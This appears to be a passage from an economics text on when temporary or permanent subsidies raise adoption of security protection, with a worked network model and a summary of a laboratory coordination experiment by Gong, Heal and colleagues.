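The same product may need both temporary and permanent support. Partial protection on the ten-contact network, at a price of 450, has a critical mass of 51% and a stable equilibrium at 96%. A subsidy of just over 86 brings the price below the 364 that protection is worth to the first buyer, and people start buying. The planner can end the subsidy once adoption passes 51%, and adoption will continue to 96%. Getting the last 4% to buy would take a permanent subsidy of about 440 for every buyer, or a permanent rule requiring purchase, because protection is worth only 10 once everyone has it.

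Strong protection has no threshold, and temporary support has no lasting effect on its adoption. At a price of 350, 76% of people buy it. If the planner gives it free to a fifth of the population, the risk to the others falls, and enough of them stop buying to bring the total back to 76%. The subsidised adopters only replace people who would have paid. To hold adoption at 83%, where total costs are lowest, the planner has to subsidise every buyer by about 290 for as long as the danger lasts.

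A planner can test whether security investments are complements or substitutes by giving protection to a randomly chosen part of a population and observing everyone else. The investments are complements at that level of adoption if the people who received nothing buy more protection than similar people elsewhere, and substitutes if they buy less. The test has to take place near the level of adoption the planner hopes to reach, because people would respond in opposite ways at 40% and 90% adoption. To find out whether there is a threshold, the planner can then withdraw the support in some places and see whether adoption holds.

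*Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 48 groups of six. Protection cost 32 and removed the player's direct risk of losing 100. Buying protection broke even if four of the other five players had it and paid off if all five did. In some groups, two players could buy it for 10 during the first 20 rounds, and the full price applied to everyone in the next 20. Other groups faced guaranteed losses equal to the average of the random ones.

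| | Random losses | Certain losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for protection, no subsidy | 71% | 64% |
| Share with two subsidised players | 79% | 74% |
| Share after the subsidy ended | 79% | 68% |

In theory, subsidising two players is not enough to tip the other four, because protection is worth only about 20 to someone with two protected partners. The subsidy still led the unsubsidised players to expect more protection from one another, and they bought more themselves. When losses were random, at least five of the six players were usually buying protection by the end of the first 20 rounds in 6 of 12 subsidised groups, compared with 2 of 10 unsubsidised groups. When losses were certain, 5 of 13 subsidised groups reached that level, compared with 7 of 13 unsubsidised groups, although the subsidy raised average purchases.

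The subsidy's effect lasted only when losses were random. Gong and colleagues explain this with a survey in which 43% of players facing certain losses, but only 22% of those facing random ones, thought the lower price was the only reason to buy. Most players facing random losses considered protection safer. That is encouraging for security, where losses are random, but it also suggests that many of these players would have bought protection whatever the others did. Most groups also started far from the trap, and none played both sets of rounds without a subsidy, so the 79% after the subsidy ended may partly reflect practice. A field trial would need some places that never receive support, so that the planner can tell whether the support caused a lasting change or the change would have happened anyway.
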